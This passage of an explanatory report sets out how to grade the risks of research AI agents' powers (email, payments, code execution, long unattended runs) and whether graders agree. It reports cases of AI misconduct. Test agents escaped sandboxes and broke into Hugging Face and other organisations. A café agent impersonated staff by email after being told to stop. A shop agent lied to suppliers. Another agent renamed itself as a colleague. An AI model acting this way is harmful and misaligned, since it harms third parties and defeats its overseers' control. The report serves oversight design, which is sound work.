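Willison at first thought that Sage should have disabled the email accounts instead of relying on an instruction. He then realised that an agent with a browser could register for a free account elsewhere, so some instruction was necessary. Blocking webmail sites would stop an agent from opening such an account, but also from doing some legitimate work.

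Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes an approval gate that Sage added later. Before an agent contacts a real person or posts on a website meant for people, it must submit the recipient and the content to Sage's staff. They approve the request only if the message would be of substantial value to the recipient. Sage chose this test because the agents often overestimated how much people would value hearing from them, or did not consider it at all. Agents do not need approval to reply to people who wrote to them first or to contact AIs outside the Village.

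This is a good test because it depends on what the outsider gains. However, the gate works only if the agent uses it. If Sage refuses a request, it tells the agent not to send the message, but the agent can still send it from its computer. The rule does seem to influence the agents. Kozobarich reports that restrictions on contacting strangers made it harder for them to find donors during a later fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders.

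The project now runs 27 agents for eight hours a day, according to Kozobarich, up from ten for about four hours a day at Christmas. At Claude Haiku's pace of six emails an hour, they could send 27 × 8 × 6 = 1,296 emails a day. Unless Sage also sets a limit that the agents cannot get around, their email accounts should still be graded N4.

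## Spending money and running code on outside machines

Ana might give her agent a card to pay the restaurant's deposit and a computer to run a program that compares menus. Both powers can be safer than an email account if they are tightly limited, but otherwise both can reach the top of all three scales.

| Power | With tight limits | At worst |
|---|---|---|
| Spending money | R2, N1, T1: a small prepaid card, good for up to ten ordinary purchases | R4, N4, T3: transfers that nobody can revoke, for any purpose |
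| Running code | R1, N0, T0: a machine with no network and a saved copy of its contents | R4, N4, T3: a machine that can reach the internet |

### Getting the money back

Suppose the agent pays an $80 deposit to the wrong restaurant. Ana's chance of recovering it depends largely on how the agent paid.

| Method | How Ana might get the $80 back | Usual class |
|---|---|---|
| Card | The restaurant refunds it, or Ana's bank reclaims it through a chargeback | R2 |
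| Bank transfer | Ana's bank asks for it back, and the recipient usually has to agree | R3 |
| Cryptocurrency | Only the recipient can return it, and Ana may not know who that is | R4 |

A chargeback is a forced refund that a cardholder's bank takes from the seller's bank after a dispute. Cardholders usually have a few months to ask for one, but they need a reason such as fraud or goods that never arrived. Ana might lose a dispute over her agent's mistake because she gave it the card. It is therefore safer to base an R2 grade on the seller's refund policy and use R3 for a seller who gives no refunds.

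Whatever the payment method, how easily a purchase can be reversed also depends on the stage of the order. If the agent orders a birthday cake for Carl, Ana can probably cancel cheaply before the baker starts work, but once the cake has Carl's name on it, the baker can't sell it to anyone else. If an unattended agent could let an order reach that stage, graders should assume that it will.

A refund can also move a loss to someone else. If Ana wins a chargeback after the baker has made the cake, the baker loses both the cake and the payment, and often pays a fee too. A team that relies on chargebacks therefore protects its own budget at the expense of sellers. Paying for mistaken orders and treating them as a research cost would be fairer.

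### What a prepaid card limits

A prepaid card with $200 on it limits Ana's loss to $200, as long as the agent cannot take on debts in her name. If the agent signs a two-year phone contract at $30 a month, she could owe 24 × $30 = $720, whatever the card's balance.

The card protects other people much less. It doesn't limit how many sellers the agent deals with, since $200 could buy one-dollar items from 200 sellers, which is N3. It also doesn't limit what the agent buys. With $20 of Ana's money, the agent might buy an advertisement that calls Carl a drunk, or a background report containing the new address of a woman who is hiding from a violent former partner, who could then find and kill her.

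To keep the grade at N1 and T1, a team has to limit the purchases as well as the amount spent. It could allow ten orders in total, only for ordinary goods from approved shops. T1 is reasonable for these shops because they offer the goods for sale and are paid before handing them over. A restaurant that holds a table for free takes more risk, so an unannounced test booking stays at T2.

Chen's system flags actions that bind a third party and, by default, holds any payment above a fixed cap until a person approves it. The cap stays the same however much of the risk budget remains. An agent might still buy the background report without approval if it costs less than the cap, because the purchase doesn't bind the woman whose address the report reveals.

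### Project Vend and the shops that followed

In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes the agent's instructions, which told it to make a profit by buying popular products from wholesalers and not to order far more than the vending machine could hold. It would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. It could also search the web and talk to customers through Slack, a workplace messaging service.

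The shop lost money, and Anthropic admits that its own employees goaded the agent into selling them products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. The failure was fairly harmless because the bargains went to staff of the company running the experiment, and the wholesalers had made a sale.

In the second phase, Anthropic put the shopkeeper under an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. The Decoder reports that discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, though the results were mixed overall. Such management can reduce losses, but it shouldn't lower the grade unless it also limits what the agent can buy.

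Andon Labs later opened shops that serve the public. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* describes Andon Market, whose owners gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. Luna chooses the stock and sets the prices, according to Bloomberg Law's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). It also hired staff, made mistakes in their schedules and placed large orders the shop didn't need. An agent that could sign such a lease itself would rate at least R3, because ending a lease early usually requires the landlord's agreement.

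An agent named Mona runs a café in Stockholm that opened in mid-April 2026. The Durango Herald reported that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. Much of the budget went on one-time setup costs. According to Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, some of it went on food the café could not use, including 120 eggs for a café with no stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them.

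Andon Labs bears most of these losses. Fortune (2026) reports that the company formally employs Luna's two full-time workers, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. It also employs everyone at the café, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. This is a good precaution because the workers still get paid when the agent loses money.

However, the precaution covers only people who are hired. When the café needed a barista, its agent advertised the job, screened the résumés and interviewed applicants by phone. An applicant whom the agent wrongly rejects gets no guaranteed pay and may never learn of the mistake.

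Mona also emailed the alcohol licensing department under the names of Andon employees, reasoning that officials would reply faster to a human. After Andon told it to stop, it did the same under another colleague's name. A spending limit would not have prevented this, because emails cost nothing to send.

An agent can harm outsiders while its account balance looks healthy. PBS reports that in an earlier vending-machine simulation, an agent promised customers refunds it never paid and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to gain leverage. If the customers and suppliers had been real, both tactics would have improved the shop's balance at their expense.

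### Sealed and connected machines

An agent that can run code can do whatever its machine can do, so the grade depends mostly on what the machine can reach.

| What the machine can reach | Worst case | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and only the team uses it | The agent wipes the disk, and the team restores a saved copy | R1, N0, T0 |
| A practice booking site on the team's own sealed server | The agent wrecks the practice site, and the team restores it | R1, N0, T0 |
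| Nothing outside, but 40 people from other projects share the machine | The agent erases the only copies of their files | R4, N2, T2 |
| The internet | The agent publishes harmful software that thousands of people install | R4, N4, T3 |

The low grades depend on having a saved copy. Without one, an agent that wipes a sealed machine may destroy months of the team's work, a loss graded R4 even though it affects no outsiders.

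Connecting the machine to the internet raises all three grades. Code can send email, post in public or use any account whose password is on the machine, so the agent gains those powers even if the team never listed them. An open connection meant only for downloading weather data also lets the agent send data out.

Researchers usually call an isolated environment for running code a "sandbox". A sandbox may not be as isolated as the team intended, so reviewers need to know what the machine can actually reach. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that agents they thought were isolated had broken into other organisations' systems.

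### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI (2026) describes the planned setup as highly isolated, with network access only for installing software packages through an internal service. The company had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks to measure their full ability.

The agents got past the restriction. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the records for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents seem to have mainly wanted to find out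 how the test's scoring worked.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents gained access to some of the company's internal datasets and to several credentials, the digital keys its services use. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials, and found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public. It could not make the internal datasets confidential again or recover the time its staff spent on the response. It also advised its users to replace their own access keys as a precaution, which is a small task but falls on a very large number of people.

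The attack also affected other organisations. OpenAI found that its agents had got into four accounts on four other services, using two in the attack and only reading the other two. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the agents also used a system belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a technology company, but did not compromise Modal's own infrastructure.

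The damage could easily have been worse. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents reached a small set of code repositories and obtained permission to write to them. Forlini quotes a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who noticed that the agents only asked for simulations of destructive commands on the company's cloud systems. Nothing in the setup required this caution, so a grader could not have counted on it.

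A grader who relied on the planned setup would probably have chosen R1, N0 and T0, and the experiment might have gone ahead without review. The right grades were R4, N4 and T3. Grading each agent separately would have made the error worse, because nothing in the plan suggested that hundreds of them might work together. The plan also included no reliable way for outsiders to learn of an escape. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, and Forlini reports that OpenAI's staff began to see signs of the escape only the following weekend.

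The experiment was designed to test how well the agents could break through barriers, so it made little sense to assume that this one would hold, even though it was a real barrier and OpenAI did not know about its weakness. Sharkey and colleagues' idea of reachable capabilities implies that a barrier that contains a weak model may not contain a strong one. For a study like this, a low grade should require a machine with no outside connection. If the team needs a connection, it should also grade what could happen if the barrier fails.

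### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

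All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. In each test, a model was given a fictional break-in exercise and told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines online. The last column below is a judgement about what victims of each kind of intrusion could restore.

| Model | Who was affected | What the model did | What victims could restore |
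|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with the same name as the fictional target | Downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | The records, if the company had a backup, but not its users' privacy |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The owners of 15 systems that ran its harmful software, including a security company | Published the software and entered the security company's database | The systems and passwords, but not the secrecy of any data it read |
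| An internal research model | A company with no link to the exercise | Broke into its systems, then stopped after recognising that they were real | The passwords, but not the secrecy of any data it read |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Third parties | Broke into their systems after failing to abort its task | The same |

Again, the plan implied grades of R1, N0 and T0, but the true grades were R4, N4 and T3. Mythos 5's software reached 15 systems in the roughly one hour it was available, but anyone could have installed it from the public collection it was in. T3 fits because the victims had little chance of finding out. Anthropic began notifying them on 27 July, although the earliest of the first three cases dated from April. The two organisations Anthropic could reach at that point had not noticed the incidents.

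This mistake would have been easier to catch than OpenAI's, because the barrier Anthropic and its partner were supposed to have was not in place at all, while OpenAI's existed but failed. Someone could have checked for it by trying to open an outside web page from the test machine before the experiment began. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking every route to the internet and watching the logs in real time would have helped expose the problem sooner. Reviewers should therefore ask for the result of a connection test on the machine the agent will use, and for a new test whenever the setup changes. This matters most when an outside company supplies the machine, because each side may assume the other has checked.

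Anthropic also changed its explanation of the models' behaviour. In July, it considered the cases closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and pursued their task recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model had stopped by itself, but this may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most of the replays. A team's assurance that its agent will stop if it finds itself outside the sandbox therefore deserves very little credit.

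An accurate plan can still be dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. A grader who read the plan would have graded it R4, N4 and T3 without needing to find any mistake.

### Web agents that left their test sites

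Agents can also visit sites they weren't meant to without attacking anyone. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Bouhenniche and colleagues (2026) tested how well websites can detect and block AI agents. They built test sites with various defences and sent six web agents and some older automated tools to visit them. In what they call "extremely rare cases", an agent left the test sites and visited someone else's.

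The researchers got their university's approval, watched the agents themselves and were ready to stop a run. When an agent strayed onto another website, they checked that it was not actively harming that site. They put the test sites at a random address so that ordinary people would not stumble on them. They meant the agents to use no outside services except those that supply tests for telling people from bots, and they kept the number of visits low.

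The study's plan involved no outsiders, but the agents had working browsers on the open web, so the affordance could reach R4, N4 and T3. The harm Fayolle and colleagues describe was trivial, and a brief review would probably have been enough, though a reviewer might have asked which accounts the agents could use. Fayolle and colleagues note that an agent running as a browser extension can inherit its user's cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites. If such an agent strays from its task, it may be able to act under the researcher's name. Giving it a fresh browser profile with no saved logins removes most of this risk.

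An agent that strays from its task can cause trouble just by reading files. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) studied how agents respond to ordinary errors, such as missing web pages. In a trial run, an agent couldn't find a file on a researcher's website, so it found the researcher's code repositories and read the text files there. One file contained a well-known AI safety test that included requests for instructions on making a bioweapon. The agent's OpenAI account was flagged and blocked, and university administrators and campus security eventually became involved.

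Jha and colleagues dropped that website from the study. For the main experiment, they gave the agents copies of ten other researchers' home pages, hosted on their own system, and an email tool that only simulated sending. But the agents could reach the rest of the internet, so the machine itself still belonged at R4, N4 and T3.

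## Acting over long periods

Ana could run her agent for ten minutes or for two weeks. Running time is an affordance, but a longer run doesn't by itself make an agent more dangerous. For example, an agent that can only compare saved menus on a sealed machine is as harmless after two weeks as after ten minutes.

*GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that started choosing its own tasks once its user had been away for more than 30 minutes, and then worked overnight. Its policy allowed it to inspect files, write reports, build tools and make reversible changes on the local machine, but not to publish, pay or make destructive changes. If the agent could not get around that policy, working overnight added little risk.

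Extra time can, however, raise the grade of other powers, as these illustrations show.

| Power | Ten minutes, with Ana watching | Two weeks, unattended |
|---|---|---|
| Reading public menus, with no private data | R0, N0 | R0, N0 |
| Emailing up to five strangers a day | R4, N1 | R4, N2 |
| Ordering from a shop that gives refunds only in the first hour | R2 | R3 |
| Editing a private file whose backups last seven days | R1 | R4 |

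### How errors accumulate

If an agent has a probability *p* of making a serious error each time it acts, its chance of making at least one in *k* actions is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Here (1 − *p*)ᵏ is the chance that every action goes well. The error rates in this table are invented.

| Actions | 0.1% chance per action | 0.01% chance per action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
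| 2,000 | 86% | 18% |
| 4,000 | 98% | 33% |

An agent can reach 2,000 actions fairly quickly. In the coding sessions that *TraceLab* (2026) analysed, agents made about 11 tool calls per request and received more than nine requests per session, or roughly 100 calls per session. At that rate, an agent would reach 2,000 calls in about 20 sessions. An agent that makes one call a minute would take about 33 hours.

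The formula assumes that *p* stays the same and that errors are independent. Suppose half of all runs have a faulty tool, which gives each action a 0.2% chance of a serious error, while the other half never go wrong. The average chance per action is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one serious error in 2,000 actions falls from 86% to about 49%, although the faulty runs average four serious errors each.

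A model can also make more errors after seeing its own past mistakes, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls "self-conditioning". This makes a second error more likely without changing the chance of the first. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that the effect disappears when models reason before they answer.

The risk can rise even before anything goes wrong, because agents lose track of early instructions. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, tested this with safety rules such as asking before deleting email. When the user had stated the rule earlier in a short conversation, GPT-5.5 finished the task while breaking the rule in 1.0% of cases. After a long conversation about other things, it did so in 12.4%. Repeating the rule in the latest request brought the figure back to 1.0%.

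Shen and colleagues also prove a version of the formula that doesn't need independence. If each action has at least probability *ε* of a serious error, however well the run has gone so far, then the probability of a serious error within *n* actions is at least 1 − (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. This assumption fails if the risk keeps shrinking towards zero. For example, a risk that starts at 0.1% and halves with every action adds up to no more than 0.2%, even if the agent never stops.

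It matters whether agents become more or less reliable as they work. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent's failure rate might stay roughly constant during a task. On that model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. In 2026 he concluded instead that the failure rate probably declines during a task.

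Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths, the usual data, cannot establish whether an agent's risk of failure falls as it works on a task. If some tasks are much harder than others, agents fail the hard ones early and the remaining tasks are mostly easy. The overall failure rate then falls over time, even if the risk doesn't fall on any individual task.

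Zhao also ran four experiments on two models. Asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. The largest part of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists the model had to read. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) likewise found that success often fell faster than the formula predicts. Judging by its results on short tasks, one model should have completed 33% of long ones, but it completed only 22%.

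Most failed tasks harm nobody, so none of these studies gives a value of *p* for serious errors. But they do suggest that a team shouldn't assume an error rate measured in a one-hour pilot will hold for two weeks.

### Undo windows that close while nobody is watching

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model trace the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible after a median delay of 67% of the run's total length. In a 24-hour run with evenly spaced steps, the error would occur after about four hours and the failure would become visible about 16 hours later. By then a shop may have shipped a mistaken order. Most of the runs were much shorter than 24 hours, so the comparison is rough.

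The agents rarely caught these errors themselves. In 72% of the failed runs, information in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that information. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but the response never fixed it.

A person therefore needs to check the run at intervals shorter than the shortest undo window the team relies on. If an R2 grade depends on free cancellation within 24 hours, a daily check could come too late, while a check every 12 hours leaves time to cancel. The same applies to backups, and Waghmare and Sufi require a team that claims R1 based on a saved copy to state how long it will keep the copy.

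Agents do not reliably stop on time when asked. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, told agents how long to work and found that Fable 5.1 typically missed the requested time by a factor of 2.9, compared with 1.2 for GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, an agent told to work for ten hours might run for 29. It is safer to have the software that launches the agent keep time, as in *MorpheusAI* (2026), where agents built simulations of living tissue for up to four hours without human help.

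### Harmless steps that add up

Suppose an agent looks up Carl's workplace on Monday, his gym on Tuesday and the train he takes home on Wednesday. Each search is R0. By Thursday the agent has a timetable of Carl's week, and a single message could give it to someone who wants to follow him.

Anyone grading these calls one at a time would probably miss the danger. In *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, He, Wang and Zhang (2026) studied runs in which agents used ordinary tools for purposes such as stealing data or deleting logs. They tried to detect the misuse with nine measures of single steps, each calculated with three different models. The best measure had an AUC of 73%, meaning that it rated a random bad case as more suspicious than a random good one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

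Models then rated each run on whether the agent kept to its role, pursued the user's goal and relied on proper evidence. These ratings reached 97% to 99%. The models had the advantage of seeing finished runs, whereas an approval gate has to decide partway through.

A gate can work better if its grading accounts for what the agent has already read. Waghmare and Sufi's session guard does this by regrading visits to unapproved sites from R0 to R4 once the agent has read any data. In their test, the guard's memory was reset for each run. A guard whose memory resets between sessions could miss a leak if the agent's notes carry over, because the agent might send out Wednesday's notes on Thursday before reading anything new.

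Before a long run, reviewers should assume that the agent will eventually read everything it is allowed to read. They can then grade each way of sending data out by the worst combination of data the agent could assemble. A team can lower that grade by clearing the agent's memory between tasks or by splitting access to private data and email between separate agents that cannot communicate.

### What the agent leaves behind

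Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, which was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes, but the account kept its new name. In a real company, people might have kept sending messages meant for Alex to the agent's account.

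Scheduled jobs can also outlast a run. *The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (2026) warns that agents' built-in loops can silently stop, and recommends using the computer's own scheduler instead. That scheduler is more reliable, but its jobs can continue after the team has closed the agent. If the two-week email study leaves behind a job that sends 50 emails a day, and nobody notices for another 30 days, the upper bound on its reach rises from 700 to 2,200 people, which is N4. The reach formula should therefore count days until the last job stops.

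Some agents also start work without a new request from anyone. In the sessions that *TraceDance* (2026) collected from OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, users wrote 31% of the inputs. Software generated the rest, including "heartbeats" that prompt the agent on a schedule.

Replies also keep arriving after a study ends. A restaurant owner may not discover a false booking until the end of the month. If the team has closed the study's mailbox by then, the owner has no way to get a remedy, and the study moves from T2 to T3. A proposal should state who will delete the accounts and jobs, and who will answer the mail and for how long.

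### How long agents run unattended

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly. Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect measure of autonomy, partly because a faster model does the same work in less time.

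More recent figures are much higher, but most are totals across several agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the median OpenAI employee ran 2.5 hours of agent turns on one day in June 2026. Employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours a day, which is possible only with several agents running at once.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). People still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents now complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help.

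Single runs can be far longer than the typical turn. *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the model had worked for 30 hours with minimal oversight while building an application. METR's task lengths, which often appear in the news, instead measure how long a person would need, and the model may finish much sooner. One example is the figure of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

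### Trigger, multiplier or renewal

The simplest review trigger based on duration sends every run above a certain length to reviewers. A one-hour limit would be easy to check, but it would flag *GenericAgent*'s night of local maintenance and miss an agent that emails 2,000 strangers in 50 minutes. A team could also avoid review by splitting a long run into many short ones or by running 20 agents at once.

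Multiplying an experiment's grade by its length would count time twice, because the reach formula already includes the number of days. The chance of a serious error also doesn't grow in proportion to length. If each action has a 0.1% chance of causing one, going from 10 actions to 20 nearly doubles the overall chance, but going from 2,000 to 4,000 raises it only from 86% to 98%.

It seems better to grade each power over the whole run, including anything the agent leaves behind, and to require another review partway through. That review limits how long errors can go unnoticed, though it doesn't prevent them by itself.

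The limit should cover actions as well as time, since the agents in *MorpheusAI* had four hours but could make any number of tool calls. Changes to the outside world are probably the best actions to count. The agent that renamed itself took 98 actions, but only the new name and the misdirected message changed anything outside it. Under the error formula, if each outside change has a 0.1% chance of being a serious error, a team can allow about 105 changes between reviews and keep the chance of a serious error below 10%. Nobody knows the true rate, so reviewers should treat such a number as a starting point.

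As with autonomy certificates, a new tool should prompt a new review immediately. *A-CPES* (2026), a framework for agents that help to run energy systems, also requires revalidation when an agent's memory changes, because the agent in use is no longer the one that passed the test. A supplier can make such a change without the team's knowledge. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a 26 March update meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. A team that started a month-long study on 1 March could have finished it with a noticeably worse agent.

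*A-CPES* also holds that a long uneventful record is not enough to justify giving an agent more autonomy, because the evidence has to come from rare conditions. Reviewers should be similarly cautious when a team's only argument for renewal is that nothing has gone wrong yet. The framework requires periodic drills for its most autonomous agents, in which staff withdraw the agent and see whether they can take over in time. A research team could run a similar test by stopping its agent halfway through the study and checking whether the emails, orders and scheduled jobs also stop.

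## How often risky actions occur and whether graders agree

The grades so far describe what an agent could do. Whether a trigger based on them is workable also depends on how often risky cases occur and whether two people would give the same experiment the same grade.

### How often agents do something irreversible

For a February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls drawn at random from its public API. Claude judged that 0.8% of the calls took irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. It also judged that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard and that 73% had some human involvement.

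The 73% figure for human involvement is probably too high, and Anthropic treats it as an upper bound. Anthropic checked Claude's answers by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it judged that nobody was involved, but that it sometimes counted people who were not steering the agent. For example, an agent that moderates comments reads human writing without anyone supervising it. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67% of calls) than in very simple ones such as editing a line of code (87%).

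Claude also scored the risk of each call from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar calls. One of the riskiest groups, at 6.0, consisted of hidden code for stealing digital keys, though Anthropic suspects that many of these calls were security tests. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4. Automatic meeting reminders averaged only 1.7, although a sent reminder is irreversible (R4). Irreversible calls can therefore be low-risk, so counting them doesn't measure how many calls are dangerous.

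### A share of calls is not a share of experiments

Suppose Ana's agent reads 124 web pages and then sends one email. One of its 125 calls (0.8%) is irreversible, but the experiment is still graded R4.

The 0.8% of calls that are irreversible could be concentrated in a few experiments or spread across many. If 100 experiments make 1,000 calls each, 800 of the 100,000 calls are irreversible. The share of experiments with an irreversible call would be 1% if all 800 came from a single mass-mailing study, and 100% if each experiment made eight. If irreversible calls occurred at random, a run of 100 calls would have about a 55% chance (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰) of including at least one.

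Anthropic could not settle this because it had no reliable way to link separate API calls into sessions. Its sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls, so a coding agent that edits files 500 times has 500 chances to appear in it, compared with one for an agent that sends a single defamatory email. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. Anthropic also could not tell whether apparent purchases and trades were real or simulated.

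A count of calls also leaves out powers that an agent has but never uses, such as access to an email account, and a trigger has to be based on grades for those too.

### Counting tools instead

Waghmare and Sufi published their reversibility classes with a registry of 536 tools, each with a draft label. They labelled 62.1% of the tools R0 and 21.5% R4. The R4 share is about 27 times Anthropic's figure, but the two are compatible because the registry includes each tool once, however often agents use it. For example, an email service with four tools for reading and one for sending has 20% of its tools in R4. If an agent reads 124 messages for every one it sends, only 0.8% of its calls are R4.

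Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the labels that makers had attached to 98,291 publicly available tools and found that only 3.1% of the tools carried a meaningful label declaring them destructive. Srikumar and Nguyen reported a much higher figure, a rise in direct action from 27% to 65%, which comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026). Stein weighted tools by number of downloads and could not see whether agents then used them. The figure also includes every tool that changes something directly, and most of those support medium-stakes work such as editing files.

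| Share | What the study counted | What qualified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | Calls to Anthropic's models | Claude judged the call irreversible |
| 3.1% | Tools on public servers | The maker declared the tool destructive |
| 21.5% | Tools in a selected list of 536 | Waghmare and Sufi labelled the tool R4 |
| 65% | Tools, weighted by downloads | The tool changes something directly |

None of these numbers predicts how many experiments a trigger would send to reviewers. A university or company could get a better estimate by grading its last 50 proposals.

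### Agreement between two people

Zhang and colleagues held workshops on phone agents that produced a detailed list of possible effects, and also tested whether people could apply the list. They trained 16 annotators and had two of them label each recording of someone using an app. The percentages below show how often both annotators gave the same answer.

| What the annotators judged | Agreement |
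|---|---|
| What happens if someone repeats the action | 95.8% |
| How much impact the action has overall | 95.0% |
| What remains after someone undoes it | 90.5% |
| How it affects other people | 77.9% |
| How it affects the user | 69.4% |
| How hard it is to undo | 55.5% |

The low agreement on reversibility is a concern for a trigger that relies on it, but the answer options may partly explain it. Annotators had to choose one of five, including "multiple steps required", "multiple steps required timely" and "multi-stage complexity". Suppose Ana can cancel a booking through a short form, for free until Thursday and for $20 afterwards. All three options fit, so two annotators could agree on every fact about the booking and still choose different answers.

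The question about overall impact had three options, each tied to a decision. An action had minimal impact if the annotator would let an agent do it automatically, moderate impact if they would want to confirm it first, and significant impact if they would insist on doing it themselves. This wording makes the question much easier to answer consistently, because annotators don't have to define impact for themselves.

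However, the 95.0% agreement may make the annotators look more reliable than they are. Agreement is easy when most cases are obviously harmless, and the annotators rated more than 90% of the recordings from two older collections as having minimal impact. It is unclear how much those recordings contributed to the 95.0%. Zhang and colleagues also mention that annotators who agreed about an action's effects sometimes disagreed on whether its impact was moderate or significant.

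### Correcting for lucky agreement

Researchers often correct for easy agreement with Cohen's kappa:

*κ* = (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) / (1 − *chance agreement*)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would match if each gave their usual mix of answers at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

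*The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026) shows how large the correction can be. Three annotators used the same written guide to decide which of an agent's 56 actions called for someone to step in. Annotator A flagged 8 actions, B 6 and C 15. The raw percentages here are calculated from these counts and the overlaps between them.

| Pair | Actions both flagged | Raw agreement | Kappa |
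|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 86% | 0.35 |
| A and C | 3 | 70% | 0.09 |
| B and C | 0 | 63% | −0.18 |

A and B agreed on 86% of actions, but they would have agreed on 78% by chance because both flagged so few. All three people never flagged the same action, so an agent that stopped whenever its supervisor wanted it to would have behaved very differently depending on which of them was supervising. The test covered only three people and 56 actions, but it suggests that a form asking simply whether an experiment "needs oversight" may get inconsistent answers.

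Kappa can also understate agreement when nearly every case gets the same answer. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists agreed 84.7% of the time on whether human reviewers' comments were correct, but kappa was only 0.12. Gwet's AC1, another way to correct for chance agreement, was 0.81 for the same judgements. It is therefore best to report the raw counts along with any corrected score.

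### The registry's assisted review

The review of Waghmare and Sufi's registry was not independent. Sufi reviewed 150 of the labels, left two unrated for lack of evidence, and approved ratings for the other 148. Of these ratings, 75 matched the registry's, 67 were higher and six were lower.

Waghmare and Sufi rightly refuse to call this 51% accuracy. An AI system proposed most of the ratings, and Sufi, who co-authored the work under review, approved 139 of them in batches. Some of the proposals contained mistakes. The registry's labels are also drafts that an AI system helped write, so when the two labels differ, either could be wrong. The result also doesn't measure agreement between independent graders. The researchers originally proposed an experiment with three such graders, but it has not taken place.

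Including every R1 and R2 tool in the review also lowered the match rate, because those tools were the hardest to grade.

| Registry label | Tools in the registry | Tools rated | Ratings that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 | 34 | 28 |
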